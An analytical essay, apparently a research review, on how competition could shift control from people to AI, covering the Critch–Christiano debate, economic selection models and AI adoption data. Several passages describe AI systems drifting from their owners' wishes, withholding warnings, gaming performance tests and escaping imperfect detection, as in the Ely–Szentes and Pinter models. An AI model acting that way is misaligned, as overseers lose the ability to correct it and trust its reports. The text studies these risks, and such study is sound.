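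Critch agreed that supporting people takes almost no resources in the long run. He thought the danger came earlier, while AI was still spreading. He described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a group forms that cares more about efficiency. Its companies automate faster, A pulls ahead, and by the time A's leaders worry about the group, they have little power over it. B then lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. Each step is too small to make the leaders of A and B negotiate.

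Christiano kept asking why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money and buy the same machines. Critch suggested that the efficient groups in A and B would cooperate more easily than A and B could, because the groups wanted the same simple thing. Christiano doubted it, because American widget makers who shared their methods freely with Chinese ones would lose business to those who charged for them. Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that served their owners faithfully could make the same bargain, so this would not be an advantage that only ruthless firms have.

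### The automated chief executive

When Christiano pressed him for a concrete decision, Critch described a company with an automated chief executive. At first, the board holds regular meetings with it, which he calls alignment check-ins, and the directors' comments bring it closer to what they want. Eventually the directors find that the meetings slow the company down, and they tell the system to act without check-ins more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead.

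The boards of rival companies do the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, and Critch mentions competition law as one reason. The chief executive now makes more decisions, including trade-offs that the directors wish it didn't have to make. Its deals with other automated companies succeed when the aim is simple, such as raising production, and fail when the aim is complicated, such as protecting what people value. Eventually, the companies use up things that people need to live.

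| Decision | Critch's view | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| The board appoints an automated chief executive and meets it regularly | No fault yet | No fault yet |
| The board drops most of the meetings | The fault starts here, because the boards have not agreed to keep them | An aligned system would still serve the board |
| The system makes trade-offs the directors would regret | It is following the order to go faster | The fault is here, because the system has drifted from what the directors want |
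| The companies use up what people need to live | The failure to agree has run its course | The systems know of a better course for their owners and don't care |

Christiano compared the system to a person who takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask. That person is not on your side if you can prevent this only by checking every day, which stops them from getting anything done. To him, keeping a board content with each decision while moving further from what it really wants was a standard example of misalignment. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the directors where things were heading.

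Critch answered that the board had already told it to move too fast for such conversations. This is not very convincing, since one meeting would be enough. But his own example contains a better answer. In it, the chief executive warns the board, and nothing changes because the directors already know the risk and can't make their rivals slow down. This explains the early stages, where the directors accept slightly worse decisions to stay in business. It explains the end much less well, because directors who expected to suffocate would have every reason to stop.

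Christiano saw another tension in the story. Critch expected companies to align one system with one owner because it would be profitable, yet the shareholders in his story end up with nothing. Critch explained that companies would make their systems reliable enough to keep or improve their competitive position, which could be far less reliable than humanity needs. Christiano was less sure that companies would manage to align even one system with one owner. He expected large companies to try hard and possibly fail, partly because many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seemed to be doing a good job.

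### Nearly aligned systems

Critch argued that alignment is a matter of degree, not something a system either has or lacks, and that small shortfalls add up. The number 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied the same way is practically zero. This calculation assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. A slightly misaligned system might help its owners correct it, but Critch doubted this would happen unless the system was already very close to aligned.

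One commenter suggested a case in which two mostly aligned systems together ruin everything. An example with ten firms and invented numbers shows how this could happen. Each firm's system gives a weight of 0.9 to human welfare and 0.1 to its own firm's resources, and both quantities start at 100. By dropping a safety measure, a firm can take a total of 100 units of resources from the other nine, but this lowers human welfare by 10 points. Its system counts a gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it drops the measure. The calculation is the same whatever the other firms do. Once all ten have dropped the measure, their gains and losses of resources cancel out, leaving each firm with 100 units and human welfare at zero.

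A weight of 0.91 on welfare would prevent this, because the gain would then be 9 and the loss 9.1. This is the kind of remedy Christiano proposes. Critch proposes that the firms agree to keep the safety measure, which would leave all ten better off. The commenter doubted that real systems would behave this way. A system that did what people would approve of on reflection would not, and one that was bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

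Another commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competition makes even two days of checking uneconomic. If checking takes a large fraction of the effort it took to train the system, the system was badly misaligned all along and nobody had noticed. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as systems improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become uneconomic.

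### Whether aligned systems would strike the bargain

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion that if the danger is a failure to agree, AI systems that are good at negotiating might prevent it. If each system did what its own user wanted, people could ask the systems to design ways to cooperate. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought the others might do the same. Kosoy was tentative and wanted more research, but she thought it plausible that aligning each system with its user would also solve most of the cooperation problem.

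Critch asked Kosoy to name a single decision in his stories that showed a system badly misaligned with its user, so that he could explain how a well-aligned system might make the same decision. On cooperation, he argued in his replies to Christiano that a chief executive that serves its board well is not automatically good at reaching agreements with other companies. Christiano accepted this, and it was why Critch wanted more researchers to work on bargaining. Kosoy's proposal also works only if the systems are both capable and aligned before the boards drop the check-ins, since a board that has stopped listening won't hear about a proposed agreement.

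Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China then accounted for more than $54 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and an even larger share of the AI industry. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an unregulated race could kill everyone, including the leaders. These governments are few enough to negotiate, and rich enough to accept slower growth and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders protect their own lives, and contrasted it with climate policy, where they mostly protect other people's. He accepted that government intervention might fail if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers. Otherwise, he thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk.

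One commenter replied with a variation on Critch's story about automatic retaliation. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that honestly try to serve them but are worse at strategy than everyone believes. The systems recommend threats that they will carry out automatically. They disclose this to the leaders but wrongly predict that no catastrophe will follow. A war then starts and moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would give irreversible authority to systems that forecast so badly. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who had seen a system outperform people at many other tasks might assume it was good at military strategy too.

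Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would drive humanity extinct this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. His later estimates were far higher.

### Matching the two uses of "aligned"

Critch considers a system highly aligned if it keeps its board satisfied under competitive pressure, but Christiano considers it aligned only if it keeps serving its owners when nobody is checking. Christiano's standard is also stricter than the replacement test, since a system with no tendency to gain power might still notice that its owners are heading into danger and not tell them.

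Critch was willing to call the companies in his story "misaligned", as Christiano does, although he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned". They agree that the production web contains misaligned systems in Christiano's sense, and that better alignment would make it less likely. They still disagree about how much it would cost to keep systems aligned in this sense. If it cost almost nothing, no board would have a reason to give it up, and Critch's story would never start. If it were expensive, firms that did without it would gain an advantage, as Christiano accepts. Christiano thinks researchers can do the most good by making alignment cheaper, while Critch thinks they can do more by helping boards and countries agree not to skimp on it.

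Christiano and Critch also disagreed about what would happen if aligning AI systems put their owners at no disadvantage. Christiano thought that the pressures Critch described would then be too weak to do anything "before the end of time", apart from wars and disputes over property. Critch disagreed because the efficient group in culture A does not care much whether humanity survives, and its AI systems already do exactly what it wants. Making AI systems more faithful to their owners would not help with owners like these. Critch thought that they too would eventually lose control, through carelessness or by choice.

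### Resistance

Christiano's case depends on AI systems serving their owners. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives a reason to doubt that people would lose control even without that assumption. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that people would fight back. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his reading, both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. Mass redundancies might weaken trade unions, for example, but they might also bring to power a government that taxes automation.

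Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and strikes in the creative industries. Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe will happen, as customers do when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank. A revolt could therefore come before AI had taken many jobs. He calls such a rupture, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

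He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrain AI for its own reasons. This conflicts with the claim that the loss of influence would be global, though in version 1c of Critch's story, competition between countries gradually reduces such differences.

Jedlička's history doesn't show that resistance succeeds. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the AI industry because their living depends on it. The governments Critch describes face much the same opponents when they consider shutting the companies down. The argument is therefore a reason to think people are less likely to be disempowered without resisting, but it doesn't show that their resistance would be likely to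 succeed.

According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. If so, a revolt would have to come while rulers still depended on human police. Once AI systems had replaced the police, their perfect alignment with the ruler would help take control from most people.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a world in which control stays mainly with people and organisations, and a growing part of people's work is keeping AI in check. This is their median expectation, and they put no probabilities on it. In slides of the same title, based on the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

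They restated their reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they say that many things slow a new ability's effect on the economy. Somebody has to build a product, companies have to reorganise their work around it, and both have to deal with regulators. A model that can price a load of timber doesn't change the freight trade until a company has connected it to the order book, persuaded its dispatchers to trust it and satisfied its insurer.

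If they are right about jobs, institutions will go on needing people's labour and thought, and the fifth premise of the argument for selection-driven control is false. They expect people to do the same work that Critch's boards gave up when they cancelled the check-ins. Slow adoption doesn't show which forecast is right, because a company could take thirty years to automate and then dismiss its supervisors. Their forecast about jobs holds only if companies that keep their supervisors don't lose to companies that dismiss them.

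The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. That doesn't follow, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Critch asked readers not to concentrate on how fast the technology takes off, because the same process could play out at different speeds. But speed matters to people trying to stop that process. Over several decades, a government would have time to notice that Birch's managers were disappearing and pass a law that let the company keep them, whereas in two or three years it might not finish consulting on one.

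## How fast competition could shift control

How long a government would have to act depends on how quickly firms that delegate to AI displace the others or lead them to delegate too. Arguments in words, such as Hendrycks's, can't settle that. In a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a mathematical model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wanted any such model to allow for people copying and recommending the AI systems that please them, at least early on, so that systems should evolve to please people. He also wanted it to allow for contracts that reward a system for doing what people want, like those employers use with staff.

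Cowen asked about selection among AI systems. Selection among institutions is easier to model because firms have measurable sizes and growth rates. The three small models below use invented numbers to illustrate what a given advantage would lead to. They don't estimate how large that advantage is.

### Faster growth

Suppose that some firms in a market delegate to AI and the rest don't, and that the delegating firms grow faster by *s* a year. Let *x* be their share of the market. The odds of that share, *x* / (1 − *x*), then grow at the rate *s*:

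*x*(*t*) / (1 − *x*(*t*)) = [*x*(0) / (1 − *x*(0))] × e^(*st*)

Going from a 5% share to a 95% share changes the odds from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, which multiplies them by 361. The natural logarithm of 361 is 5.89, so the shift takes 5.89 / *s* years.

| Growth advantage *s* | Years from 5% to 50% | Years from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 59 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 20 |

The delegating firms gain market share slowly at first. With an advantage of 0.10, they hold about an eighth of the market after ten years, 28% after twenty and 51% after thirty. A regulator who checked after a decade would find that firms run by people still did most of the trade.

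The advantage could grow as AI systems improve. If it started at zero and rose by one percentage point a year, the shift from 5% to 95% would take about 34 years. But *s* is a difference in growth, which is harder to achieve than a difference in productivity. A firm that becomes 10% cheaper to run may pay the saving to its shareholders, or may be unable to find the drivers it needs to expand.

AI use can also spread along the same curve when people copy each other. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes people who compare their results with someone else's and tend to switch to whichever way of working gives better results. Its equation for the share of AI users has the same *x*(1 − *x*) term as the growth model. But the shift can happen much faster, because people can switch without waiting for a rival to fail.

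Their model also includes two kinds of feedback. People who rely on AI lose skill, which makes working without it less attractive, while AI-assisted work becomes more alike and so less valuable. If the first effect is strong enough, the population can settle either at low use and high skill or at high use and low skill. In their main example, where a fully skilled person working without AI earns 1, AI use stays low until its basic benefit reaches about 0.93, then jumps, and doesn't fall back until the benefit drops to about 0.33. A tax that brought the benefit back down to 0.93 would therefore not undo the jump. The model concerns individuals, but a freight company whose staff have forgotten how to price a load is in much the same position. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) reaches a starker result in its own model, where AI use that has become dominant stays dominant whether or not the AI is aligned.

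### Firms that grow and firms that change

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cited, can separate the effect of growth from the effect of firms changing their minds. Let *z* be the fraction of its decisions that a firm delegates, and *w* the factor by which the firm grows. Then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average growth factor, and Δ*z* is the change in one firm's delegation. The first term measures selection between firms and is positive if firms that delegate more also grow more. The second term is the average change within firms, weighted by their growth factors.

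Take three firms of equal size.

| Delegation before | Growth factor | Delegation after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.7 |

The covariance is 0.0067, and dividing it by the average growth factor of 1.05 gives a first term of 0.006. Each firm raised its delegation by 0.1, so the second term is 0.1. Average delegation rises by 0.106, from 0.4 to 0.506, and selection between firms accounts for only about 6% of the rise.

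Selection between firms is weak here because a growth gap of a few percent moves little market share in a year. If no firm changed how much it delegated and the growth rates lasted for ten years, average delegation would reach 0.46, which is less than the firms reached in a single year by each delegating a little more. For selection to produce the same increase in a year, the most automated firm would have to grow by 75% while the least automated shrank by 75%. Selection also can't raise the average above 0.6, the level of the most automated firm, unless some firm delegates more than that.

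So a fast shift towards AI would probably come mostly from managers who copy their rivals or fear them. Whether that still counts as selection depends partly on the unit being counted. Suppose the three firms stay the same size and the least automated one copies the most automated, which raises average delegation from 0.4 to 0.53. None of this rise is selection among firms, because no firm grew, but all of it is selection among ways of working, because the most automated way now has two users and the least automated has none. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds another level by treating the AI agents inside firms as units that also replicate and undergo selection.

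*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "intensity of selection" broadly, to cover both how quickly agents learn their peers' successful behaviour and how quickly users or developers replace agents. Copying a successful rival also fits the definition of selection-driven control. The definition fits less well when a board automates because it fears that its rivals will. The board is responding to competition, but no practice has yet spread by succeeding. Other firms may automate for reasons unrelated to competition, such as their owners finding checking tedious.

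The Price equation puts all three in the same term. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, labels everything outside the first term "stochastic", even though that includes decisions a board has debated for months. The competition test separates the cases better. If market shares were guaranteed, the copying and fearful boards would have much less reason to automate, while the bored owners would automate anyway.

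If firms hand control to AI mainly because they fear falling behind, it could happen in an industry where no careful firm has closed and no automated firm has grown unusually fast, so anyone watching for those early signs would miss it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a related problem, in which automation cuts workers' incomes and so their spending. Every firm can see this happening, yet competing firms still automate more than they would if they decided together, and the excess grows with the number of firms. The firms in that model lose customers rather than control, but it shows that competitors may not stop even when they see the danger.

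### The cost of errors

The growth model assumed that delegation helps. Suppose instead that a firm which delegates a fraction *d* of its decisions gains extra growth of

*ad* − *bd*²

a year. The first part is the saving in time and wages. The second part is the cost of mistakes that nobody caught. It rises with the square of *d* because firms tend to hand over routine decisions first and difficult ones last. The best level of delegation is *a* / 2*b*, or full delegation if that comes to more than 1. The table sets *a* at 0.10.

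| Cost of errors | Extra growth at *d* = 0 | At *d* = 0.5 | At *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| *b* = 0.05 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |

When errors are expensive, the fastest-growing firm delegates half its decisions, and a firm that delegates everything grows no faster than one that delegates nothing. A firm that dismissed its checkers would then lose ground to competitors. When errors cost half as much, full delegation gives the fastest growth. So competition favors removing oversight only when oversight costs more than it saves, which in this model means that *b* is at most half of *a*.

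Even then, growth alone would remove it slowly. With *b* at 0.05, a firm that delegates everything outgrows one that delegates half by only 0.0125 a year, so it would take about 470 years to go from 5% to 95% of the market. But a board that did the same calculation could dismiss its checkers immediately.

Human oversight can also become less valuable without any improvement in AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people learn to check work by first doing routine work, so firms that automate entry-level jobs stop training the people who could supervise the AI. In both cases, the checkers catch fewer mistakes, so the firm has less reason to pay them.

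The same paper points to a larger omission. Firms keep the gains from automation and pass the risk of catastrophe to others. In the formula, *b* covers only the errors the firm pays for. Suppose the full damage to everyone corresponds to *b* = 0.20 and the firm bears only 0.05. The best level for everyone together is then 0.25, but the firm chooses 1. Making firms liable for the rest of the damage would bring the two levels closer, at least for damage a firm could pay for without going bankrupt.

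People may also keep an advantage over AI. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), copies of the same AI system share the same weak spots, while people have different ones, so a well-chosen human team can beat a more competent AI. Firms would then have a commercial reason to continue employing people. But the model also allows AI agents to coordinate directly with each other and form their own organisations.

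### Published models

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes built the first model that partly satisfied Cowen. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that make consumer goods and copies of themselves. Each machine's software determines how many copies it makes before it turns to consumer goods. An efficient machine makes exactly one, which replaces it. A faulty machine makes slightly more, so faulty machines spread and people get fewer goods. If buyers can read the software perfectly, faulty machines sell for a low price, firms give them less electricity, and they die out. If buyers see only an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made, the only stable outcome is that machines make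 nothing but machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect signal, however precise.

For example, suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, and the probability of an error falls in a straight line to zero as its size rises to 0.1. Suppose also that buyers destroy all of a machine's copies whenever the signal is too high to have come from an efficient machine. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is then detected 12.5% of the time and leaves 0.92 copies on average, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5% of the time and leaves 1.005 copies on average.

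That is about the best a cheating machine can do here, and at that pace cheating machines would need nearly 1,200 generations to go from 5% to 95% of all machines. Halving the largest possible error roughly quadruples the time. Ely and Szentes show where such an economy ends up, but not how soon it gets there. If a generation lasts as long as a factory, 1,200 generations could take longer than a civilisation lasts. Hendrycks, however, expects generations of AI systems that last minutes or less.

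The proof also assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the maximum error. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01 machine would be detected 5% of the time and leave 0.96 copies, and buyers who destroyed suspicious copies could keep every cheating machine out. Cowen suggested other changes. Rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and he thought people should have better options than destroying the faulty machines they detect, such as contracts.

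The closest recent model of firms that delegate in competitive markets comes from Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, many identical firms each own a fixed amount of AI capacity and leave an AI agent to divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job the test was supposed to measure. The agent tries to raise both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity that agents across the economy divert, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output.

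Pinter finds that prices limit how much capacity the agents divert. When they divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work for their staff to build on, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and since the agents care somewhat about profit, they divert less. But a disaster would reduce profits without reducing the agents' scores. As a disaster becomes more likely, the agents have less reason to do useful work and divert more, which makes a disaster more likely still. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

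Pinter also finds that firms can invest too much in AI because each ignores its own small contribution to the shared risk, although in an example with two industries, one industry invests too little. Extra checking by every firm at once doesn't necessarily make people better off, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Firms can help by agreeing to move a little spending from AI capacity to checking. To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers led to low diversion and little added risk, but this is weak evidence about AI systems because they supplied the values.

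This model shows that markets can discipline a misaligned agent if the agent cares about profit. The model can't show how quickly control would shift, because its firms are identical and none gains market share from another.

Models that do include selection are less reassuring. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares people who don't use AI, people who use it to support their own work, and people who let it replace that work. Both kinds of AI users spread at the expense of non-users, but those who let AI replace their work can then displace those who use it for support. Yet in the paper's simulations, populations that began with a tenth using AI for support after 18 generations overtook those that began with a tenth using it as a replacement, because their work stayed more varied. Selection between individuals thus favors the choice that is worse for the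 group, as with Critch's boards.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models a population of AI farmers who trade with each other to make beer and choose how much of it to send to people. Beer they send can't go toward expanding, so a farmer who sends half expands half as fast as one who sends nothing. Chassang ran the game with language models whose written principles could change each round. Farmers who shared unconditionally soon disappeared. Those who refused to trade with selfish farmers lasted longer but eventually failed too. The most successful farmers shared and refused trade only while their own kind formed a large majority. Chassang intends the farmers to stand for firms and governments as well as AI systems, so the result suggests that institutions that keep people in charge could protect themselves by refusing to deal with those that don't, at least while they are in the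 majority.

That strategy requires each farmer to see the other's principles before trading, which buyers in Ely and Szentes's model cannot do. Mohseni (2026) reaches a similar condition in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while something reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Mohseni says the penalty could come from monitors, developers who retire a bad variant, or customers who leave it. But customers can leave only if they notice the problem, and the simulated audience in El and Zou's experiment had no way to tell that a sales pitch had made up the detail about silicone on a watch case.

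## How strongly firms and states are selected, and whether reliance on AI pays

The growth model assumes that institutions that delegate more to AI have an advantage, and calculates how long a shift toward them would take. They have this advantage only if they perform better in practice, and if performing better brings them a larger share of resources or leads others to imitate them. Economists were debating the second condition long before institutions could delegate to AI.

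### From profit to survival

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) sought to explain why markets look orderly when nobody in business can foresee the results of their decisions. He argued that a firm can survive without maximising its profit. It has to make some profit, but for that it only needs to do better than its actual rivals. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Soon only the cars on that road would still be moving, although none of the drivers had chosen it for the petrol.

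Managers' accounts may therefore be a poor guide to what is happening in their industry. Suppose wages rise and every manager truthfully tells a survey that they haven't changed their staffing. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm still ends up using less labour. Similarly, AI could spread because the firms that had it survived, even if every board truthfully denied that its rivals' AI had influenced it.

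Alchian also warned that lasting success can be due to chance. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A few firms that prospered after handing their decisions to AI would therefore be weak evidence that doing so pays, unless we also knew how many had tried it and failed.

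He treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Managers copy whatever successful firms have in common because they can't tell what caused the success. A haulier might copy Alder's software, for example, even though Alder owed its profits to a depot next to the motorway.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article, and so do mainstream economists who see it as a defence of the idea that firms maximise profit. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of that defence in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), where he compared businesspeople to an expert billiards player who plays as if he knew the equations of motion. He thought firms that didn't behave roughly as if they were maximising their returns were unlikely to stay in business for long.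 If he was right, the third premise needs little further support, because surviving firms will end up close to the most profitable level of delegation.

Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that markets select for profitable behavior only under certain conditions. Profitable firms have to use their profits to grow, and many pay them out instead. They also have to keep doing what made them profitable, or their growth won't spread that behavior. And circumstances have to stay stable long enough for the behavior to remain profitable. AI makes this last condition hard to meet, because a company may replace its models every few months, and a level of delegation that was reckless with one model could be sensible with the next.

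Winter and Richard Nelson built their own theory on these points in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms follow routines, which are settled ways of setting prices, hiring people and ordering supplies. A firm keeps its routines while they earn enough and searches for better ones when they don't, and profitable firms expand. In some of their simulated industries, firms that only copied did better than firms that paid for their own research. Birch could likewise let Alder discover which decisions its software gets wrong, then buy the version that works. Delegation would spread through the trade, but Alder would gain little from going first.

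### How often the better firm wins

In his review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reported that, within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Gaps that large shouldn't last if markets removed weak firms quickly.

Part of the difficulty is measuring productivity. Suppose two haulage firms have the same lorries, drivers and fuel. One carries 120 loads a week at £90 each. The other carries 100 loads at £108 each, because customers like the person who answers its phone. Both take in £10,800, so they would look equally productive if measured by revenue, although the first is 20% more efficient.

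*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separates the effects of technical efficiency and customer demand on firms' survival by studying industries with data on both prices and quantities. It finds that each affects survival, and that earlier work understated both effects by mixing them together. It also concludes that earlier studies underestimated the productivity of new firms, because new firms charge less than established ones.

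A firm with people in charge can also survive despite being less efficient than its automated rival if enough customers will pay extra to deal with a person. But the finding about new firms suggests that a company built around AI from the start might displace older ones before they could change.

Other studies have found that selection is weaker than textbooks suggest. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). A firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained little of its growth. Improvements in its productivity explained more, but most of the variation in growth had other causes. Ryan Decker and colleagues, in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), found that the growth of American businesses has become less responsive to their productivity since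 the 1980s.

If AI made a firm 15% more productive and only a fifth of that gain became faster growth, the firm's advantage in the growth model would be 0.03 a year, and firms using AI would take nearly two centuries to go from 5% to 95% of the market. They would have to keep their lead all that time, which is hard when rivals can buy the same software.

### Who uses AI

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses were using AI, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with the Bureau's earlier ones because the survey used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in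 the US Economy*, reports that the share under the old wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

The survey counts each firm equally, so the figure doesn't rise when firms that use AI grow faster than others. It rises only when firms take up AI or when firms that use it replace firms that don't. An increase of two-thirds in a year is far more than closures and start-ups would normally produce, so most of it must have come from existing firms adopting AI. This fits the Price equation example, in which nearly all the increase came from within firms.

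*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, shows that most of this use is shallow. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and they accounted for 32% of employment because large firms are more likely to use it. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. AI had led to job cuts at just 2%.

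Managers in McKinsey's annual survey report much higher use, partly because the survey reaches bigger companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The share of organisations scaling up AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenues above $1 billion and stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

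If agents are a real advantage, the organisations gaining it are those that were already large. That could speed up selection-driven control, because a few decisions would affect much of the economy. It would also leave governments with fewer companies to watch.

### Whether users do better

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) comes closest to measuring the growth advantage. It links records of what 21,559 American firms spent on AI to data on their workforces. After adopting AI, the firms that spent most increased their employment by about 10% and their entry-level jobs by 12%. Light spenders showed no significant change in employment.

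The result supports the premise that relying on AI goes with growth, but the growth consisted of hiring people. AI use may not have caused it, since companies with money to spend on AI may already have been expanding. The researchers work for Ramp and Revelio Labs, which supplied the data. Even if the whole 10% were a lasting yearly advantage, such firms would take 59 years to go from 5% to 95% of a market under the growth model.

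*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms using AI more broadly perform better commercially. But firms that used it in more functions and spent more on it were more likely to have cut jobs. The link with commercial performance is again a correlation, and well-run firms may simply be quicker to adopt new technology.

Survival is the hardest outcome to study because generative AI is so recent. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, draws on a longer record of manufacturers' use of older kinds of AI, with data from 2017 and 2021. Adoption lowered productivity and profit at first, especially at older businesses. Among manufacturers that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew more strongly. If some early adopters ran out of money while productivity was down, the survivors' growth overstates what a firm could expect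 from adopting AI.

Respondents to McKinsey's survey report modest profits from AI. Eight in ten told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Some 6% were "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its effect as significant. These are opinions, and few managers can know what profits would have been without AI. In one of the few checks on such opinions, respondents overestimated AI's effect. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had.

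### Writing software and releasing it

Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, so software is the best place to look for gains that should later appear elsewhere. The first gains were small. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research that found a 3.6% rise in productivity by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. Beginners used AI for more of their code but hardly benefited.

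*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI coding tools. It matched each person who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. On four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, although more new apps appeared.

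Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity shows how tight the limit is. Let *C* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, and give the two equal weight:

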